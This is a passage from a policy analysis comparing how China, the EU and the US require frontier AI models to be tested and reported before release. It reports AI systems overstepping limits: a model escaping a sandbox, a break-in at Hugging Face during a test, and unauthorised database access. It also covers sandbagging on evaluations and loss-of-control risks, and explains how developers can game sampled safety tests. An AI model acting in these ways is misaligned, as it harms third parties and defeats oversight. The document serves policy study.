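|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

The last column is closer to the standard, which requires a pass from both the human judges and the software. Real results would fall between the two columns, because the draws come from the same bank and so overlap, and because software may miss things that people catch. The size of the bank also matters. If it holds exactly 2,000 questions and the model always answers a given question the same way, a draw of 1,000 covers half the bank, and a model that answers 89% of the bank acceptably passes a single draw only about one time in eleven.

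Repeating the test undoes much of this protection. With a one-in-six chance each time, a developer that draws new questions without changing the model has a better than even chance of passing at least once in four tries, and an 84% chance in ten. If the model has to pass two independent draws, an even chance takes about 24 tries, which is tedious but inexpensive for a company whose software can ask and score the questions. The standard doesn't limit the number of draws or require developers to report the failed ones. A higher pass mark would help, but it would also fail more good models. If the model needed 915 correct answers, the 89% model would pass less than 1% of the time, but a good 92% model would fail about a quarter of the time. Counting every attempt would help without that drawback.

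The choice of questions is a far bigger problem than sampling error. A model at 89% gives 110 bad answers per thousand, compared with 100 for a model at 90%, and few users would notice the difference. A poor model, at 87%, passes a single draw only about once in 500 tries. But the standard encourages developers to collect questions that provoke risky answers and use them to improve the model, and doesn't require them to keep these separate from the assessment questions. A developer can therefore train on questions very close to those in its own assessment.

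A model can score much lower on harder questions set by someone other than its developer. A research lab at Fudan University tested several chatbots with difficult questions about socialist core values. ByteDance's model came top with a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, against 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, a second-hand account of *Financial Times* reporting. If the figures are right, even the best model would have fallen far short of a 90% mark on the lab's questions. This is why the official tests in steps five and six matter more than the developer's own score.

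### Enforcement

Under the Interim Measures, regulators can issue warnings, criticize providers publicly, order them to correct problems and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. It told the developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

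The CAC itself has since become more active. In 2026 it ran a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, whose targets, according to Sabio, included failure to complete filing or registration. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The product total covers every kind of violation, including bad labelling and weak content filters, so it does not show how many products had skipped the approval process. But it is more than six times the number of services and applications on the official lists, which suggests that many AI products in China operate outside them.

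CSET's translators question how enforceable the standard's stricter rules on training data are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Towards tests for cyberattacks and loss of control

Chinese policy documents increasingly cover dangers that the filing standard leaves out. In September 2024 TC260 published a safety framework that did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A second edition in September 2025 added the prevention of loss of control as a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), describes automated cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It also includes principles for grading risks and an appendix on managing AI agents, systems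 that carry out tasks with some independence.

The frameworks are guidance, but other measures are closer to binding rules. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a compulsory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said would be the first of its kind in the world. A state-led safety benchmark for large models has been in development since July, but Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) describes it as addressing data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents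 as fact).

The need for stronger checks became clear in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at the UK AI Security Institute. Moonshot has had a service on the CAC's list since the early days of filing, but GB/T 45654 includes no test for that behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of sandboxes and attack real systems. China could add such a test fairly easily, since its officials already receive every public model before launch, with the filters off. They would need different questions, and testers who can judge an agent's actions as well as a chatbot's answers.

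## Meeting the European Union's rules before a model goes on the market

In the EU, the developer of a top-class model must test the model itself and report the results, but it can release the model when it is satisfied, without prior approval. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can act against the developer afterwards. In China, a developer has to wait until officials have finished testing its model.

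The Act's instructions on testing are short. The main one, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document its adversarial testing. The article names no protocol and sets no pass mark. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts whom the Commission appointed, supplies most of the missing detail.

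The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that codes of practice grant no presumption of conformity, so regulators don't have to assume that a company obeys the law because it signed the Code. Still, a signatory can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it meets its duties, while other companies have to come up with their own method and defend it.

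### A timetable for one model

Suppose the developer of Model A, the invented model that is good at hacking, has signed the Code and realises on 1 March 2027 that the training run will cross the EU's threshold. The developer plans to release the model on 1 September and takes the full time allowed at each step.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | The developer notifies the Commission | Two weeks after it learns that the model will cross the threshold |
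| 12 April | It approves its safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 19 April | The AI Office has the full framework | Five business days after approval |
| 7 June to 2 July | The developer advertises for outside evaluators | 20 business days, which the Code gives as an example |
| 5 to 30 July | Its own staff and the outsiders test the model | At least 20 business days for most risks, also an example |
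| 1 September | The model goes on sale and the AI Office receives the model report | By the time of release |
| 22 September | The full report arrives, if the developer sent only an interim one at first | Up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith |

The last two rows show that a developer can send its report on the morning of the release, and that the AI Office might not see the full test results until three weeks after customers get the model.

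These duties also apply when a developer sells a chatbot instead of the model inside it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into one of its own products. Tools that a company uses purely internally are exempt, unless they contain a systemic-risk model. The Act may therefore cover some internal deployment, although the Commission's wording is unclear about models that staff are only experimenting with.

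### What the developer has to test

The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other risks, for example to public health or democratic processes.

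The developer writes scenarios for each risk. For Model A, one might be a criminal gang using the model to shut down hospital networks. The tests must then bring out at least as much of the model's ability as that gang could. Testers call this elicitation. The developer would have to give the model hacking tools and plenty of computing time, and train it further if the gang could do the same. Under the Code, developers should also reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by doing badly on purpose, and include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour.

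Adversarial testing must also cover the model's safeguards, which the developer has to attack with disguised requests and with further training meant to remove them. The developer must test the safeguards more thoroughly the more its case for release depends on them. Model A's safeguards would need very thorough testing, because its developer's case for release would probably depend entirely on the model refusing to help hackers.

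The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, this estimate may be a percentage range or a single word such as "moderate". The developer compares it with the risk tiers in its own framework. These tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Model A's developer might define one tier as breaking into a small company's network and the next as breaking into a well-defended bank without human help. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as failing to detect part of the model's ability in testing.

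If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, the Code forbids it to go ahead. The developer can withhold the model, limit who may use it or add safeguards, and must then repeat the assessment. A signatory must therefore act on its own findings, which Article 55 does not explicitly require. But the developer chooses the risk tiers, and no official has to agree with them.

### When outsiders must test the model

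Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each risk. The evaluators need expertise in that risk, experience testing models, and good information security. The developer picks them and explains its choice in the model report. An early draft gave officials a bigger role by naming the AI Office as a possible tester before deployment, according to The Decoder, a German news site on AI.

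A developer may do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer must show that it scores no higher than a reference model on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and that it creates no materially different danger. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. A company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together can put most of its effort into Opus, the largest. If it shows that Opus is safe and gives the smaller two similar safeguards, they need little further work.

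That seems a sensible way to save effort. It applies to each risk separately, so a model that is better than its reference only at biology needs outside testers only for biology. The choice of reference is more questionable, because any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve, even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. However, models from mid-2025 are now weak enough that no frontier model could pass as their equal.

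The second exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators early on and fails to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify the omission to the AI Office. This exception should worry regulators because the Code sets no minimum pay for the work, so a developer could offer too little to attract anyone.

 A company that offered poor terms could advertise for four weeks, find nobody willing and go ahead without outsiders.

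Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

### What the AI Office receives

The model report has to justify the decision to release and list the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all the relevant test results, the methods behind them, any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can ask for more samples. The samples may be the most useful part, because they let officials see whether the model failed a hacking task or lost its connection halfway through.

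If a developer makes a material change to a model, such as another round of training, it must finish a new assessment and update its report before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Signatories need to publish only summaries of these reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

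### Who signed the Code and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. When it signed, xAI said that other parts of the Code and the Act would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

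Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention risk tiers or outside evaluators. But Meta must still comply with Article 55, and a company that designs its own way of complying may face more legal uncertainty than one that follows a text the Commission has already accepted.

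### The AI Office's powers and its first use of them

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main tools:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code.
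- Under Article 93 it can request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101 it can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Model A's developer, with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. For Model B's developer, which earns $100 million, it is €15 million, because 3% of turnover would be only $3 million.

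The AI Office used the first of these tools within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

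Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably right, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but according to Mondaq, a provider can face the full 3% fine for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model or answering it misleadingly.

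The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will support enforcement.

Some people wanted a faster start. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé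 Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit group, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. A Commission official told Soares that the Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission also faces pressure against strict enforcement. President Trump threatened the EU with retaliation after it announced a fine against Google under a different law.

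### High-risk systems

The Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems. If another company builds a hiring tool on Model A, that company must put the tool through a conformity assessment before selling it, to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Model A's developer still has its own duties under Article 55.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company assesses its own product. The exception is biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, whose makers may need a certificate from a notified body unless they follow official European standards. A notified body is an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the maker follows the procedure in those laws, which often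 involves a notified body. The 2026 amendments clarify that adding AI to such a product does not by itself require the maker to hire one.

Where the EU requires a certificate, a product must be approved before it is sold, usually by a private company. A maker of face-recognition software may therefore need outside approval to sell it, while the developer of a model that can break into a bank's computer systems does not.

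The amendments postponed these rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but they did not change when the duties for general-purpose models start. The high-risk dates below come from the amended Article 113 and Article 111, and the date for older models comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| What the rules cover | Date they apply |
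|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems that are already on sale when the rules start are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A company can therefore avoid the assessment for years by selling a hiring tool before December 2027 and making only minor changes to it afterward.

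### Self-assessment, vague wording and cost

Critics of self-assessment object that a company with a product to sell chooses the tests, sets the limits and decides whether it has passed. The drafters' answer is documentation. Staff at the AI Office can compare a company's conclusions with its raw samples and its outside evaluators' reports, and the Office can then run its own tests. This safeguard depends on the Office being willing and able to check, so it was encouraging that the Office asked about external evaluations in its first letters. The drafters were themselves worried about its ability, and in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for a dramatic increase in its funding and staff.

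The Code's wording is often loose. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. The Code's glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which does little to settle a dispute between an evaluator who wants access to the model's internal workings and a company that offers only a chat window. The Code lists forms of access that may be appropriate, including access to the model's internal activity and to a version without safeguards, but the company decides which of them apply.

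The Code's drafters say its wording is flexible because AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and they ask readers to interpret the text by its purpose. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as adequate, and the AI Office chairs a group of signatories that is meant to apply it consistently. Exact numbers have their own problems, as China's test standard shows, but the drafters could have made some provisions firmer and still left room for the science to change. For instance, they could have set a minimum testing period instead of offering 20 business days as an example.

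The cost to developers seems a weaker objection, at least for the largest ones. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with leading AI companies' public documents, and for most measures found relevant passages from at least five companies. Companies had therefore already said they would do much of this work, though a policy document doesn't prove that they did it. Smaller companies may send less detailed reports.

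The drafters expect the burden to fall on too many companies. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the EU's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They suggested updating the threshold, but after Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026, raising it to 10^26 operations looks like a mistake because it would exempt many of the models the chapter was written for. Their other ideas, such as criteria based on a model's abilities or a quick way for a company to show that its model is not at the frontier, would spare small developers without exempting those models.

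## Meeting testing and disclosure rules in the United States

No federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model before release or to report what any tests found. The binding rules come from the states, mainly California, and mostly concern what a company publishes. The federal government did require reports for a little under fifteen months, until a new president cancelled the requirement by executive order.

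### The Biden order and the rule that never arrived

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of any relevant red-teaming. Until NIST could write fuller guidance, the order listed the abilities of concern, which included a model making biological weapons easier to develop, finding and exploiting software flaws, or copying itself. Companies had to report any test results, but the order did not require them to test for these abilities.

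In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information to the government, especially about their safety tests. The Commerce Department did not publish the reports or name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ever persuaded a company to change or delay a model because of a report.

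That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to require the reports every quarter. Each company would have told the Bureau whether it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The Bureau had already run a pilot survey and expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule.

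### Testing by federal agencies

The one remaining federal testing duty applies only to the government's own agencies. It comes from memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

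Suppose a veterans' hospital wants a tool built on Model A, the invented model that is good at hacking, to decide which patients doctors see first. The Department of Veterans Affairs must test the tool under realistic hospital conditions before using it, and must plan how to reduce the risks. It must also write an impact assessment, train the staff and keep monitoring the tool. If the vendor won't share the model, officials can send the model questions and judge its answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.

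Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example because it would hinder critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

The duty applies to the hospital's tool, so the developer can sell Model A to everyone else in the meantime. The hospital's test would check whether the tool ranks patients sensibly, not how well Model A can break into networks. Because the memorandum is a White House instruction to federal agencies, a later administration can replace it without Congress, as this one replaced the Biden administration's version.

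### What California requires before a release

The hypothetical Model A, as first described, used too little compute to fall under California's law, SB 53. If its developer used another 6×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.1×10^26, which is enough for the law to apply. With revenue of $10 billion, the company would then be a large frontier developer and have to meet all of the law's duties.

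The company must first publish a safety framework. This must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover how the company reduces such risks, how it protects the weights from theft, who inside the company makes sure staff follow the rules, and how it reviews all this before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

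The act prescribes no particular test, but a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework. A company whose framework promises to test every model for hacking ability therefore breaks the law if it skips the test. This comes fairly close to a testing duty, except that the company decides how much testing it must do. As a result, a developer that completes nine of ten promised evaluations is in more legal trouble than one that promises only two and completes both.

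The developer must publish a transparency report on the model by the time of release and, as in Europe, can do so on launch day. Every frontier developer, including a small one such as Model B's, must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

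The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards. The act sets no minimum for these assessments, so a week's work by one consultant might be enough. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

After release, the developer must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger. That protection is especially important under this law because outsiders who read a developer's framework usually can't see whether it is followed.

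Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Model A's developer earns that much in under an hour. The equivalent maximum under the EU AI Act would be $300 million. A company that is taken to court may worry more about its reputation than about the fine, but a fine this small gives it little financial reason to delay a profitable launch.

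### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing that removed the ban. The final act requires developers to publish a framework and report on their models, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

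New York's main addition is a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If Model A broke into another company's servers and its developer recognised a reportable incident on 1 March, the developer would have to notify New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A company with customers in all three jurisdictions will probably prepare one report and send it to each.

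Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. The auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, so a company that follows a weak one could still get a clean report.

These laws are similar partly by design. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus in frontier AI regulation. Companies can accept this approach because they have mostly written such documents already, but that is also a reason to doubt how much the laws change.

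### SB 53's first year

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its requirements took effect in January 2026. A November 2026 Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues treats the law as a way of producing evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait, so California makes companies disclose what they know and hopes to write better rules later.

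By that standard, the first year's results were mixed. The study describes dangers that had become real since the act passed, such as models that found unknown software flaws and got into other organisations' databases without permission. It concludes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the supply of people who can evaluate models. It also argues that the state will need a further response to a newer problem, AI that fully automates AI research. Officials had yet to settle basic matters such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to deal with first.

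Few people can settle them. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another now works at Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers is at OpenAI.

The study's summary mentions no fine or lawsuit under the act, and the two best-known disputes have been about what its wording covers. One concerned the break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident. The other began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework promised that models with that rating would have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims nobody gave it. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it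 had meant only models that could also work on their own for long periods.

Whoever was right, the argument shows a weakness in letting companies write their own obligations. A legislature or a court can correct a vague statute for everybody, but a company benefits from vague wording in its own framework, which it can rewrite and publish a justification for within 30 days.

More evidence should be available from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, with the companies' names removed.

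### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California nearly adopted a much stricter law, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or help cause a mass-casualty attack or at least $500 million in damage, and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for repeat violations.

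Unlike an approval requirement, the bill left the developer to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, though the attorney general could have sued if it judged badly. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, objected to this in Myrow's radio report from the weeks before the veto, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, because he thought providers would find it difficult or impossible to know what they were supposed to do. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House, called the bill well intentioned but ill informed, while Elon Musk supported it.

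Ng had a point about uncertainty. The meaning of a phrase like "unreasonable risk" becomes clear after years of lawsuits, and there were no earlier cases about AI models to learn from. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting each company define its own duties, but that also removes the pressure on companies with low standards to raise them.

Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, arguing that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones might prove as dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 supports his factual claim. However, the law he signed exactly a year after the veto has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test for its main duties. It therefore has the flaw he objected to and fewer of the vetoed bill's safeguards.

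| Law | Tests before release | Outside check | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Those that its own framework promises | None required | A framework, and a report on each new frontier model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Those that its own framework promises | None required | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois (in stages, 2027 and 2028) | No prescribed tests | Yearly independent audit | Disclosures from 2027, a framework from 2028 |
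| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Required, with records that others could use to repeat them | Yearly independent audit | Its safety protocol, with redactions |

### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want the federal government to go further than the states. The table covers the proposals that deal most directly with testing. The entries in its last three rows are based on Hashim and colleagues.

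| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Can the government block a release? | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | The Energy Department | A company that refuses to take part may not release its model | No override |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July 2026) | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | No routine approval step; the developer decides under its own framework | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
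| FRONTIER Act, as revised (November 2026) | Independent verifiers | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Independent verifiers | Yes, and an advanced model needs approval first | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, December 2026) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the danger is unacceptable | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

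The oldest of these proposals is a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would make developers submit advanced models to an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which has long experience of classified testing because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, enough to matter even to Model A's developer over a few months. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company whose model did badly could still release it. Officials would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules.

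### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill grew out of their earlier Great American AI Act draft. It is much more detailed than most of the other proposals and resembles SB 53 with extra inspectors.

A large developer would publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their safeguards, monitoring and governance are adequate. To get its licence, the organisation would have to submit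 the benchmarks and methods it planned to use.

The licensing rules deal sensibly with the familiar problem of inspectors who are reluctant to upset an industry they depend on. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier could show that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to document the faults they find.

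The standard it would apply is weaker. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If officials estimated that Model A had a 1% chance each year of helping to cause a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. A product that earns its maker $10 billion probably benefits its customers by more than that. On a literal reading, Model A would pass easily, although most people would want a nuclear plant with the same odds closed, or at least repaired.

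The text also lets the official in charge, a new under secretary for AI security, raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Presumably the drafters expected chips to get cheaper and wanted to spare smaller companies. After Anthropic's disclosure, the official is more likely to need to lower the threshold than to raise it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Trahan's November rewrite of the House bill would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Hashim and colleagues still consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three new ones because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

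### Approval, inspection and emergency powers

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think its approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, but on terms set by Congress. Licensing once had industry support too. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models a few years ago.

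Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government officials would work inside AI companies and test models before any release and also before internal use, which no state law requires. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as a break-in during a test. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

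Under the MONITOR Act, Model A's developer would have to ask for permission to release it, so any delay in the decision would hold up the launch. Under the SAFE AI draft, the model could go on sale unless the commerce secretary stepped in, so a slow government response would not stop the launch. Inspectors already on site should, however, know about the model well before then.

The SAFE draft would give the secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main testing rules would begin in September 2028. The sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Maloy says companies should be able to show they have "done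 their homework" before wide use.

Other proposals focus on stopping a model after it has caused trouble. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably would not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing, and the break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

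Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes Anthropic's own draft bill, which would require developers to test their models and have independent evaluators assess them. Evaluators who found an imminent risk on the scale of the catastrophes SB 53 covers would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

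The court's role protects companies from the political pressure that worries critics of the current arrangement, and Anthropic has a direct interest in that protection after the export restrictions of June 2026. But the judge can act only if the danger is foreseeable and imminent. If a model would be very useful to a terrorist group but no known group is about to use it, the danger might not count as imminent.

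At the other end of the range, Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat, has proposed a charter system modeled on the one for national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and doesn't define an AI company.

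### Whether federal rules would replace state ones

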